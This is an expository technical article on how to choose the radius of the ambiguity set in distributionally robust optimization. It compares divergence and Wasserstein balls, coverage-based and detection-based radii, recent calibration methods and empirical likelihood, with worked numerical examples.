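# Choosing the radius of the ambiguity set in distributionally robust learning

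## What an ambiguity set is and what its radius does

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for training models and making decisions when the available data may not describe the future exactly. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, while DRO picks the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a set of candidates, called the ambiguity set. In much current work, this set is a ball containing every distribution within a fixed distance, the radius, of a nominal distribution, which is usually the empirical distribution of the training data. The practitioner has to choose the radius, which largely determines what the method protects against.

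The worst-case approach was in use before ambiguity sets were defined as balls. In 1958 Herbert Scarf used it to work out how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that sets defined by moments always include some distributions that ample data would rule out, because very different distributions can share the same moments. Partly for this reason, researchers turned in the 2010s to balls around a reference distribution, which the user can shrink until only the reference distribution is left.

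### Why the training average misleads

Write ℓ(θ, x) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on an example x. Given n examples, ordinary training (statisticians call it empirical risk minimization) solves

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ).

The minimum training loss tends to be lower than the loss the model will have in use, for two reasons, only one of which goes away with more data.

Sampling error is the gap between the data and the distribution that produced them. For a model fixed in advance, the training average is an unbiased estimate of the true expected loss. But training picks the model that looks best out of many, so it selects partly for luck. Suppose a hundred classifiers all have a true error of 5%, make their mistakes independently, and are tested on the same 500 examples. The best result among them will be an error of around 3%. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019)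 give the general argument in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, where they call the problem the optimizer's curse. The expected value of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the expected values, so the chosen model's training loss understates, on average, even the best loss achievable with full knowledge of the distribution. This bias shrinks as the sample grows.

Distribution shift is the difference between the distribution the training data came from and the one the model is used on. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of speech recognizers that work badly for people with minority accents. In one of their experiments, they train a model on handwritten digits and test it on typed ones. A million more handwritten digits would make the estimate of the handwritten distribution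 very precise, but would not reduce the difference between handwritten and typed digits.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, add a third problem, contamination, in which errors enter the data before training as outliers or bad measurements. They compare DRO with robust statistics, which deals with this problem. Robust statistics discounts an odd-looking point because it may be a mistake. DRO does nearly the opposite, giving more weight to a point with a high loss because future data may contain more like it.

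### The DRO problem and its two common sets

With P̂ for the nominal distribution and D for some distance between distributions, the DRO problem is

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ, X)], where U = {Q : D(Q, P̂) ≤ radius}.

The modeller picks θ, and then an imaginary adversary picks the distribution Q in the ambiguity set U that gives θ the highest expected loss. If the distribution the model faces in use lies in U, its expected loss there cannot exceed this worst-case value. The guarantee does not cover distributions outside U, and whether real shifts lie inside such balls is contested. Which distributions U contains depends on D as well as on the radius.

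The first common choice of D is an f-divergence. Let qᵢ be the weight that Q puts on example i, where the data put 1/n on each. The likelihood ratio n·qᵢ is then the factor by which the example has become heavier or lighter, and the divergence is the average of a convex function f of these ratios, with f(1) = 0:

D_f(Q, P̂) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(n·qᵢ).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(t) = t log t − t + 1. Chi-square divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)², and the chi-square numbers below follow this scaling. If Q doubles the weight of one fifth of the data and cuts the weight of the rest to three quarters, its chi-square divergence is 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.25, while its KL divergence is about 0.10. Because the same change in the data gives different values, a radius can be interpreted only if the divergence is specified.

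An outcome that never occurred in the data has nominal probability zero, so any weight on it makes the likelihood ratio infinite, and with it the chi-square or KL divergence. Every distribution in a chi-square or KL ball, however large ρ is, therefore only reweights the observed examples. (Total variation, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, grows slowly enough to allow unseen outcomes, but Kuhn and colleagues note in their survey that most authors add a condition that excludes them.) Reweighting is a natural model of a change in how common the observed cases are. If a clinic's records include a few patients over eighty, some reweighting describes a clinic full of them, but no reweighting produces a patient with a disease that nobody in the records has.

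The second common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures the work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of earth:

W_p(Q, P̂) = (min over transport plans of the average of ‖x − x′‖^p)^(1/p).

A transport plan lists how much probability mass moves from each point x′ to each point x. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution whose Wasserstein distance from the data is at most ε. With p = 1, this is the smallest average distance the mass must move, so the adversary may move every example by ε, or leave 99% of the mass in place and move the remaining 1% by 100ε. Mass can land anywhere the modeller considers possible, even where there are no data points. Kuhn and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer Wasserstein balls, since KL balls leave out "black swans".

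A Wasserstein ball needs a norm to measure how far apart two examples are, and ε has the units of that norm. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the same ε describe a much smaller set of changes. A divergence radius has no units, and the divergence does not depend on whether the points that gain weight resemble the points that lose it.

### From radius zero to the worst outcome

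At radius zero, both balls contain only P̂, and DRO is ordinary training. As the radius grows, the set can only gain distributions, so the worst-case loss of any given model cannot fall. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) add in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, for sets of this kind, this loss is concave in the radius, so each equal increase in radius adds no more loss than the one before.

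If the ambiguity set contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, DRO becomes classical robust optimization, which ignores probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022, *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*). A distribution that puts all its weight on one of n training examples has chi-square divergence n − 1, so a chi-square ball with ρ = n − 1 contains every reweighting of the training set, and the worst-case loss is the largest training loss. In a Wasserstein ball, the worst outcome may lie outside the training set. If the loss has no upper limit over the possible outcomes, the worst-case loss keeps increasing with ε.

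The useful radii lie between these extremes, as a simulation by Duchi and Namkoong illustrates. They generated 2,000 training examples in which one linear rule held about 95% of the time and a different one held in the remaining 5%, where the first input was unusually large. Ordinary training fitted the common rule but fitted the rare cases poorly. They also trained models at radii from 0.001 to 4.5. As the radius grew, the 90th percentile of the loss fell and the average loss rose slightly.

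### What a small radius adds to the loss

For the chi-square ball, a short argument shows exactly what the adversary does. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) gives it in full. For a fixed model, let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i, and let m and V be the mean and variance of these losses over the training data.

Write each weight as qᵢ = 1/n + uᵢ. The weights must sum to one, so the changes uᵢ sum to zero. The chi-square constraint becomes

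(1/n) Σᵢ (n·qᵢ − 1)² = n Σᵢ uᵢ² ≤ ρ.

The expected loss under the new weights is m + Σᵢ uᵢ(ℓᵢ − m), where subtracting m inside the sum changes nothing because the uᵢ sum to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the second term is at most √(Σuᵢ²) × √(Σ(ℓᵢ − m)²). The first factor is at most √(ρ/n) and the second equals √(nV). Hence

worst-case loss ≤ m + √(ρV).

Equality needs changes proportional to ℓᵢ − m, which gives the weights

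qᵢ = (1/n) × [1 + √(ρ/V) × (ℓᵢ − m)].

The adversary adds weight to examples with above-average loss and takes it from the others, in proportion to the distance from the average. This works so long as no weight has to go below zero, that is, so long as ρ ≤ V/(m − smallest loss)². Within that limit the formula is exact. Beyond it the formula overstates the worst case, and a bound of Duchi and Namkoong, converted to the scaling used here, says that it does so by at most ρ times the range of the losses. For small ρ that is minor next to a term of order √ρ, so in general

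worst-case loss ≈ mean + √(ρ × variance).

A small radius therefore acts as a penalty on variance, and it can change which model DRO picks. Suppose model A has mean loss 0.30 and standard deviation 0.50, and model B has mean loss 0.33 and standard deviation 0.20. Under the approximation, A's worst case is 0.30 + 0.50√ρ and B's is 0.33 + 0.20√ρ, which are equal at ρ = 0.01. DRO picks A below that radius, as ordinary training would, and B above it. Duchi and Namkoong prefer the worst-case form to adding a standard-deviation penalty directly to the loss, because the worst-case form stays convex whenever the loss is convex, so standard methods can find its minimum. With a direct penalty, the objective can have many local minima.

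Other smooth divergences behave the same way up to a constant. Blanchet and colleagues give the general term as √(2ρV/f″(1)), which is √(ρV) for chi-square and √(2ρV) for KL. Because of the square root, the term grows more slowly as ρ increases. For chi-square, raising ρ from 0 to 0.01 adds a tenth of a standard deviation to the loss, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 adds only another tenth.

Wasserstein balls instead penalize the steepness of the loss, in proportion to ε. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is at most the mean loss plus ε times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the steepest rate at which the loss can change as an example moves. For logistic regression, if the adversary may move the inputs but not the labels, Blanchet and colleagues report that the worst-case loss exactly equals the training loss plus ε‖θ‖, where the norm is dual to the one that measures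 distance. This is ordinary norm regularization, so anyone who has tuned such a penalty on a logistic regression has in effect chosen a Wasserstein radius.

Changing the radius can also leave the decision unchanged. Gotoh and colleagues study an inventory problem with a type-1 Wasserstein ball, where the steepest slope of the cost is the same for every order quantity within the range of past demand. The penalty is therefore constant over that range. The robust order equals the ordinary one for a wide range of ε, then jumps at larger ε to a quantity below the smallest or above the largest demand ever seen, which they call not sensible. Tuning ε more carefully would not have helped the firm, because the problem is the shape of the set.

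A radius can also be interpreted in terms of tail averages. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as a DRO problem in which no likelihood ratio may exceed 1/α. Every distribution that meets this limit has chi-square divergence at most 1/α − 1. A chi-square ball of radius ρ therefore covers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share 1/(1 + ρ) of the data, and its worst-case loss is at least the CVaR at level 1/(1 + ρ).

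### A classifier with 5% error

Take a classifier that gets a share p of its examples wrong, and count each mistake as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0. The mean loss is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the worst-case error over a chi-square ball is

p + √(ρ·p(1 − p)).

Here the formula is exact up to ρ = (1 − p)/p, where the worst case reaches 100%. For p = 0.05, this limit is ρ = 19.

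| Radius ρ | Worst-case error | Weight on each mistake | Weight on each correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | ×1 | ×1 |
| 0.01 | 7.2% | ×1.44 | ×0.98 |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | ×2.38 | ×0.93 |
| 1 | 26.8% | ×5.36 | ×0.77 |
| 19 | 100% | ×20 | ×0 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but one can correctly report its robust error as 7% or 27%, depending on the radius. Choosing between these figures requires a reason to think that the share of hard cases might grow by about half, or fivefold, and that reason has to come from outside the formula.

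In this example, for any fixed ρ, the worst-case error rises with p until it reaches 100%. So if the loss only counts mistakes, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error, or ties for it, at every radius. The radius can affect which model is best only if the loss is graded, as in the example of models A and B.

### Equal numbers, different sets

Radii from different papers are often not directly comparable, because the papers scale the divergence differently. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann define chi-square with (t − 1)², while Levy and colleagues, Gotoh and colleagues, and both papers by Duchi and Namkoong use ½(t − 1)². A radius of 0.1 under the halved definition equals a radius of 0.2 under the other, so the worst-case error of the 5% classifier at radius 0.1 is 14.7% with the factor of ½ and 11.9% without it.

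The 2016 paper also divides by the sample size, so its ball has radius ρ/n. With 10,000 examples, ρ = 1 in that paper corresponds to a radius of 0.0002 in the notation used here, which gives a worst-case error of 5.3%. A radius of 1 in the notation used here would give 26.8%.

Other conventions also differ between papers. Some authors measure Wasserstein-type balls by the average squared distance without taking the root, so their radius is ε². KL and chi-square are not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions gives a different ball. The α in CVaR is the share of cases in the tail for Levy and colleagues but the share outside it for Gotoh and colleagues, so the worst 5% is α = 0.05 in the first paper and α = 0.95 in the second. Before comparing two radii, it is safest to check f, the order of the arguments, any division by n and, for Wasserstein, the norm and the power.

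### What should the radius stand for?

Conversions of this kind establish what a radius means, but not which one to use. That choice depends largely on which of the two gaps between training and use is the concern. If it is only sampling error, the radius should shrink as data accumulate. The standard error of the training average is √(V/n), so a chi-square radius of c/n adds √c standard errors to the loss. With 10,000 examples and c = 4, ρ is 0.0004 and the classifier above has a worst-case error of 5.4%. There is no reason for the radius to shrink if the concern is shift. Duchi and Namkoong accordingly use a radius of order 1/n for performance on the distribution that produced the data and a fixed radius for performance under shift. They offer two heuristics for the fixed case, but call the right general choice of f and ρ an "important open question".

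What divides the field, then, is what the radius should stand for. There are five main answers:

- It should be large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with a stated probability, such as 95%.
- It should be just large enough to make the resulting confidence statement about the loss exact, which usually takes a smaller set.
- It is a tuning parameter, and the right value is the one that does best on held-out data.
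- It should measure the shift that one expects between training and use.
- Nobody should choose it directly: fix an acceptable loss instead, and pick the decision whose loss exceeds it most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data.

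## The view that the set should contain the true distribution

The most direct way to choose the radius is to treat the ambiguity set U as a confidence region for P, the distribution that produced the data. Suppose U is built from the data so that it contains P for at least 95% of the datasets P could produce. Whenever U contains P, every model's worst-case expected loss over U is at least as high as its true expected loss. This includes the model that DRO picks after looking at the data, for which the optimizer's curse can make ordinary confidence intervals invalid. The bound needs no correction for the number of models searched, because whether U contains P does not depend on the model. It does not depend on the loss either, so a hospital could use one set of plausible patient distributions both to plan staffing and to order drugs.

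In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) call the worst-case loss a certificate for the chosen decision. In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011) want an ambiguity set to fit the data and have a statistical meaning, and a confidence set does both. The user picks a confidence level, and the radius follows from it. This is practical because most analysts can say whether they want 90% or 99% confidence, but few have an opinion on whether ρ should be 0.1 or 0.3.

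### A radius for data in categories

Ben-Tal and colleagues start from outcomes that fall into k categories with unknown probabilities pᵢ. In n independent observations, category i makes up a share p̂ᵢ. The divergence between the true probabilities and the observed shares is

D_f(P, P̂) = Σᵢ p̂ᵢ f(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ).

With plenty of data every ratio pᵢ/p̂ᵢ is close to 1, so only the shape of f near 1 matters. There f(1) = 0, and one can also take the slope f′(1) to be zero, since adding a multiple of t − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives

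D_f(P, P̂) ≈ ½ f″(1) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²/p̂ᵢ.

The sum, times n, is a version of Pearson's goodness-of-fit statistic. In large samples it follows the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of categories because the probabilities must sum to one. (This chi-square is a probability distribution, not the divergence of the same name.) So the set contains the true probabilities about 95% of the time if

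ρ = f″(1)/(2n) × (95% quantile of chi-square with k − 1 degrees of freedom).

For ten categories, the quantile is 16.92. The Burg divergence, f(t) = −log t + t − 1, is the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. It has f″(1) = 1, so with 30 observations ρ = 16.92/60, or about 0.28. The chi-square divergence has f″(1) = 2, so its radius is about 0.56 for the same confidence.

A Burg radius of 0.28 gives a large set. If each of the ten categories came up three times in the 30 observations, the set includes a distribution in which one category has a probability of 44%. An ordinary 95% interval for that category alone would end at about 27%. The set extends further because it has to cover all ten probabilities at once. Henry Lam showed in 2019 that a bound on the loss usually doesn't require a set this large.

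The number of observations needed for a given radius rises with the number of categories. With 100 categories, a radius of 0.28 takes about 220 observations instead of 30. Ben-Tal and colleagues offer a way to reduce the radius when the analyst knows that the probabilities follow a family with only d free parameters. In that case, d replaces k − 1 in the formula. With two parameters, the radius in the example with 30 observations drops from 0.28 to 0.10 at the same confidence level, provided the family is right.

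The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, but there are only three observations per category. If all ten categories are equally likely, there is a 37% chance that at least one never appears in 30 observations. A KL or chi-square ball around such data gives the missing category no weight, so it excludes the true distribution at any radius and cannot reach 95% coverage. The Burg divergence grows slowly enough for large t to allow unseen categories. At a radius of 0.28, the adversary may give them up to 25% of the total weight. The order of the divergence's two arguments therefore determines whether the coverage goal is attainable.

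### Continuous data and the dimension problem

With continuous data such as prices or temperatures, nearly every observation is different and there are no ready-made categories. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a KL ball around such data contains P with probability zero. Every distribution in the ball gives positive probability to each observed point, whereas a distribution with a density gives any single point probability zero. An analyst can sort the outcomes into bins and apply the formula above, but the guarantee then covers only the probabilities of the bins, not how outcomes are distributed within them.

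Wasserstein balls do not have this defect, because they contain continuous distributions as well as discrete ones. To size them, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a bound that the mathematicians Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin published in 2015. It limits the probability that n observations in d dimensions lie further than ε from the distribution that produced them. For ε ≤ 1 and d other than 2,

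Pr[W₁(P, P̂) ≥ ε] ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n ε^max(d, 2)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the failure probability β, for example 5%, and solving for ε gives the radius, once n is large enough for it to be at most 1:

ε = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂ n))^(1/max(d, 2)).

Unlike the formula of Ben-Tal and colleagues, this one is valid at finite n. But the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on how fast the tails of P fall off, so the user has to assume something about P in order to compute a radius that is meant to protect against not knowing P. (The bound also requires the tails to fall off at an exponential rate or faster, which is automatic if the outcomes have a known finite range.)

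The exponent is the more serious problem. In three or more dimensions the radius shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. That is 32 times as much in five dimensions, 1,024 times in ten, and about a million times in 20, which is still a small number of dimensions for machine learning.

Better constants would not help much, because the rate comes from geometry. Turning a smooth distribution into n points means moving each bit of mass at least as far as the nearest point, and in high dimensions the nearest point is far away. For a uniform distribution on the 20-dimensional unit cube and a million observations, a volume comparison shows that the average distance to the nearest observation is at least 0.57. Any Wasserstein ball that contains the true distribution must therefore have a radius of at least 0.57, for any sample. Two random points in this cube are only about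 1.8 apart, so the adversary may move every example almost a third of the way to another randomly chosen one. By contrast, the standard error of a fixed model's average loss, estimated from the same million observations, is a thousandth of the loss's standard deviation.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do not recommend their own formula for practical use, and they give three reasons why it is too cautious. With the computable values of c₁ and c₂, the ball misses P with probability far below β. The worst-case loss may exceed the true loss even when P is outside the ball. The formula also uses only the size of the dataset, not its contents. They advise choosing the radius by bootstrapping (recomputing on resampled data) or cross-validation instead, as they do in their portfolio experiment.

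Both this formula and the one for categories account only for sampling error. With unlimited records from last year, they would give a radius of zero, even if this year's customers were quite different.

### Sizing the set by detection errors

Macroeconomists have a related rule for people who do not fully trust their model. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent describe a decision maker who wants a policy to work well across a set of models surrounding an approximating one. They use detection error probabilities to judge how large that set should be.

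The calculation compares the approximating model, A, with the worst-case model at a given radius, B. A statistician receives T observations from one of the two and applies a likelihood-ratio test, choosing the model that makes the data more probable. The detection error probability is the average of the test's error rates when A is true and when B is true. At radius zero the models are identical and the error probability is 50%. As the radius grows, B becomes easier to distinguish from A and the error probability falls. The user chooses an error probability, say 10%, and takes the radius that produces it. A model much easier to detect than this would probably have been noticed in past data, so there is little point in guarding against it.

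Suppose, for example, that A is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and B is the same except that its mean is μ. With T independent observations, the error probability is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −μ√T/2. It equals 10% at μ = 2.56/√T, where the KL divergence between the models is μ²/2 = 3.28/T. Fifty years of quarterly data make T = 200, so the rule guards against an error in the mean of up to 0.18 standard deviations, and the KL radius is 0.016. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011), by the same two economists, applies detection theory to the harder case where the decision maker is also unsure about hidden states or parameters.

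The detection rule resembles the coverage view. The radius again shrinks like 1/T, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that a Wasserstein ball can also be viewed as the set of distributions that pass a goodness-of-fit test. But the detection rule compares the nominal model with one alternative at a time, so its radius does not depend on the number of dimensions. Suppose the outcome in the example has 20 independent components, each with unknown mean, and the set is centred on the sample average. A 10% detection error still gives a KL radius of 3.28/T, whereas 95% coverage requires 15.7/T. The smaller ball contains the true means only about 0.2% of the time. Choosing a 10% detection error is therefore a judgment about which alternatives deserve attention, and it does not give 90% confidence that the set contains the true distribution.

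### Learning the centre and calibrating the radius

Several papers from 2026 keep the coverage goal and try to reach it with smaller sets. One approach is to improve the centre of the set, the nominal distribution, which is often the output of a predictive model, such as a forecast of how long a power cut will last given the weather. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that a misspecified model forces a minimum radius. If every model in the family is at least two hours from the true distribution in Wasserstein distance, a ball around the fitted model needs a radius of at least two hours to contain the true distribution. Refitting on more data does not lower this minimum.

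Diagnostic-transport DRO keeps the model unchanged and learns its errors from held-out pairs of contexts and outcomes. For each pair, it computes the probability u that the model assigned to outcomes no larger than the observed one. If the model is right, the values of u are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If half of them exceed 0.8 for some kind of weather, the model's forecasts for that weather are too low, and the outcome it placed at the 80th percentile is really the median. The method uses such discrepancies to build a map that corrects the model's quantiles. In this example, the map moves the median to where the model's 80th percentile was. The method then applies the map to every distribution in the ball, which corrects the centre and changes the distance that defines the ball.

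For outcomes between known limits, Zhou and colleagues prove that the transformed set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α if the radius is

ε = (range of outcomes) × [r + √(log(4/α)/(2m))].

Here r bounds the error in the estimated distribution of u with probability at least 1 − α/2, and m is the number of scenarios drawn from the model. If power cuts are capped at 48 hours, coverage is 95%, m is 10,000 and r is 5 percentage points, the radius is 3.1 hours. Both terms go to zero as the amount of calibration data and the number of scenarios grow, so there is no longer a minimum radius.

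The result requires independent calibration pairs from the population in which the decisions will be made. It also requires a valid r, which brings back some of the earlier difficulties. The paper suggests bootstrapping r but calls the resulting radius a proxy, because resampling does not establish the bound. It also describes an estimator with a proven r, which averages over calibration cases whose context lies near the current one. The problem of high dimension now comes from the context instead of the outcome. With 20 context variables, few cases lie near the current one, and even under favourable smoothness assumptions, halving the estimator's error takes about four million times as much data.

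In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, refitting eventually did about as well as diagnostic transport when the only error was a shifted mean. Diagnostic transport led to better decisions when the model family had the wrong variance or tails. It also did well on outage records from an Indianapolis utility, with a base model fitted to 2014–2016 and monthly decisions from 2017 onwards. These experiments support the corrected centre more than the radius formula, because Zhou and colleagues tuned the radius on validation data or on the preceding 12 months, and consecutive months from a changing power grid are not independent draws from one population.

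A second approach borrows from conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of held-out scores to set a threshold for future ones. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on one task. The task is to use K scores, such as a model's prediction errors, to find a threshold that at least 90% of future scores will stay below. The threshold must meet this requirement for 95% of the calibration samples one might draw. Because each score is a single number, this approach also avoids the dimension problem.

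In its simplest version, conformal prediction moves to a higher percentile. With 1,000 scores, it uses the 93.9th percentile of the sample instead of the 90th, and this works for any distribution. Wasserstein DRO stays at the 90th percentile and adds a radius in the units of the score. Certifying that radius requires a positive lower bound m on the density of the scores over their range. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a sample of 1,000 gives a radius of 0.043 when m = 1 and 0.43 when m = 0.1. A normal distribution has no such bound, so the formula gives no radius.

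Long and colleagues observe that, because m is usually unknown, people tune the radius in practice and thereby lose the guarantee. In their simulations with a radius of r₁/√K, r₁ = 1 was enough for uniformly distributed scores, but normal scores needed r₁ = 4 and exponential scores needed r₁ = 6. They recommend conformal prediction as the default. A tuned DRO radius can be more accurate when scores are heavy-tailed or few, since even the best conformal version needs at least 29 scores to give a finite threshold at these settings.

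All of this assumes that future scores come from the same distribution as the calibration scores. To allow for a shift, Long and colleagues assume that one can turn the old distribution into the new one without moving any score by more than η. Both methods then add η to their thresholds, so the total DRO correction is a sampling radius that shrinks with K plus a shift radius that does not. The calibration scores carry no information about η, so it has to come from prior knowledge or from data gathered after the shift, or the user has to treat it as one more parameter to vary.

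Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, combines the two approaches. One model predicts the distribution, and another predicts how far off that prediction will be, using features such as the sample size and volatility. To correct the second model, Guo takes a collection of separate calibration tasks, each with its own data and its own true distribution. In each one, Guo measures the actual distance between truth and prediction and subtracts the predicted distance. With 99 calibration tasks, the 95th smallest of these differences is the safety margin for the next task. (Fewer than 19 tasks give an infinite margin.)

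The resulting set contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%, whatever the quality of the two models, if the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, meaning that nothing about its order or origin sets it apart from them. Measuring the distances also requires knowing the true distributions, which is possible in simulations. Elsewhere, the user needs a substitute that is known to be rarely smaller than the real distance. Guo makes no coverage claim for real financial returns.

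In 25,000 simulated inventory problems, Guo's sets contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time on average. Coverage ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand pattern and sample size, so a user who always faces the same kind of problem may consistently get coverage near the lower end. Higher coverage did not lead to better decisions. A plain set around the data with a bootstrapped radius had 91.1% coverage but lost about half as much as Guo's sets, relative to the best possible order. For the learned centre, a calibrated radius and a fixed one almost three times as large led to the same orders, as expected from the inventory problem of Gotoh and colleagues, where the penalty was the same for every sensible order.

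Guo also deliberately broke the exchangeability condition, using a neural network that predicts the distribution from context. At a nominal level of 95%, coverage was 94.7% on new tasks like the old ones. It fell to 91.0% on contexts below the range of the calibration data, 76.2% on contexts above it, and 19.4% when the predictive model was deliberately misspecified. On a sequence of 1,500 observations with an abrupt change, a rule that kept adjusting the radius as outcomes came in covered 94.9% of them, compared with 59.3% for the fixed rule. The adjusting rule took 123 observations to recover after the change, so it suits users who see outcomes quickly and can tolerate some misses.

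The result that most challenges the coverage view comes from 4,000 simulated portfolio problems. The calibrated set contained the true distribution in 95.3% of them. The bootstrapped set around the data, with a radius less than a quarter as large, never contained it, yet the worst-case loss over that set was at least as high as the true loss in every problem. The coverage figures are rough because Guo approximated the distances, with an average error of about 25% in the ten cases that allowed an exact check.

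## The view that the radius should make the resulting confidence statement exact

The worst-case loss is at least as high as the true loss if the ambiguity set contains some distribution under which the chosen portfolio does at least as badly as it really will. Such a set can be much smaller than one that has to contain the true distribution, which explains Guo's portfolio result.

Most users want a confidence statement about one thing, such as the expected cost of an order or the coefficients of a regression. A set that covers the true distribution supports statements about everything else too, including the probability that demand falls between 12 and 13 units, so it has to be larger. Some statisticians and operations researchers therefore start from the statement the user will make, for example that the expected loss is below some figure with 95% confidence, and look for the radius at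 which such statements are true 95% of the time. On this view, a 95% bound that holds 99.9% of the time is badly calibrated, because it makes decisions more cautious than the user asked for.

### Lam's newsvendor experiment

Lam (2016) measured how much extra caution the coverage rule adds in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. A newsvendor buys x units at 3 each, sells them at 10, recovers 5 on each unsold unit and loses 4 on each unit of unmet demand. The loss is the amount by which profit falls short of 40. Lam fixed the order at x = 30 and drew demand from an exponential distribution with mean 20, rounded to k evenly spaced values up to 50, so the true expected loss is known exactly.

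In each of 1,000 trials, Lam drew 30 demands and built a Burg-divergence ball around the observed shares. The ball's radius, set using k − 1 degrees of freedom, should make it contain the true probabilities 95% of the time. Lam then found the lowest and highest expected loss in the ball and checked whether the true expected loss lay between them.

With five demand levels it did so in 99.6% of the repetitions, and with ten or more in 100.0%. Lam then changed only the degrees of freedom, from k − 1 to 1. The last column of the table gives the large-sample probability that the smaller ball contains the true distribution.

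| Demand levels | Radius, k − 1 degrees | Loss covered | Radius, 1 degree | Loss covered | Distribution covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 99.6% | 0.064 | 94.1% | 57% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 100.0% | 0.064 | 94.4% | 8% |
| 15 | 0.39 | 100.0% | 0.064 | 95.4% | 0.4% |

So a set that almost never contains the true distribution can give an interval for the loss that is right about 95% of the time. The textbook interval, the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, did about equally well.

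The excess follows from the square-root approximation for small radii. For any smooth divergence, the coverage rule puts the worst case about √q standard errors above the average loss, where q is the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. That is 3.1 standard errors for five demand levels, 4.1 for ten and 4.9 for fifteen, when 1.96 would be enough. Recording demand on a finer grid widens the interval, even though it gives the newsvendor no new information about how uncertain the average loss is.

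Lam also ran the experiment with continuous demand, where a ball of reweighted data points cannot contain the true distribution. The interval with one degree of freedom still covered the true loss 91.9% of the time with 20 observations, 92.8% with 30 and 94.5% with 50.

### Empirical likelihood and the number 3.84

The theory behind the smaller radius is empirical likelihood, which the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988. It builds a confidence interval for a mean by asking how far one must reweight the data to reach each possible value. Let ℓᵢ be the loss of a fixed decision on example i. The likelihood of a set of weights wᵢ is their product, which is highest when every weight is 1/n. For a candidate mean μ, define

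R(μ) = max of ∏ᵢ (n·wᵢ), over weights that sum to one and satisfy Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ = μ.

The best weights have the form wᵢ = (1/n)/(1 + λ(ℓᵢ − μ)), with λ chosen so that the weighted mean equals μ. R equals 1 at the sample mean and falls as μ moves away from it. Owen proved that, at the true mean, −2 log R(μ) approximately follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom when n is large. The 95% quantile is 3.84, so the values of μ with −2 log R(μ) ≤ 3.84 form a 95% confidence interval.

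Lam points out that this is already a DRO calculation. The smallest Burg divergence of any reweighting with mean μ is −log R(μ)/n. So μ lies in Owen's interval exactly when some distribution in the Burg ball of radius 3.84/(2n) has mean μ, and its upper end is the worst-case loss over that ball.

The chi-square ball makes it easier to see why there is only one degree of freedom. A ball of radius r around data with mean m and variance V reaches a worst-case loss of m + √(rV), so reaching the true mean μ takes a radius of (μ − m)²/V. By the central limit theorem, μ − m is approximately √(V/n) times a standard normal variable Z, so the radius needed is about Z²/n. Since Z lies within ±1.96 with 95% probability, and 1.96² is 3.84, a radius of 3.84/n is enough 95% of the time. The number of categories does not affect this radius, because the ball only has to contain one distribution with the true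 mean.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extend Owen's result to all smooth f-divergences. They scale each divergence so that f″(1) = 2, which (t − 1)² already satisfies, and write the radius as ρ/n. Suppose the decision is fixed in advance and its losses have finite variance. As the sample size n grows, the probability that the range of expected losses over the ball contains the true expected loss tends to P(χ²₁ ≤ ρ), where χ²₁ is a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. Setting ρ = 3.84 therefore gives a two-sided 95% interval.

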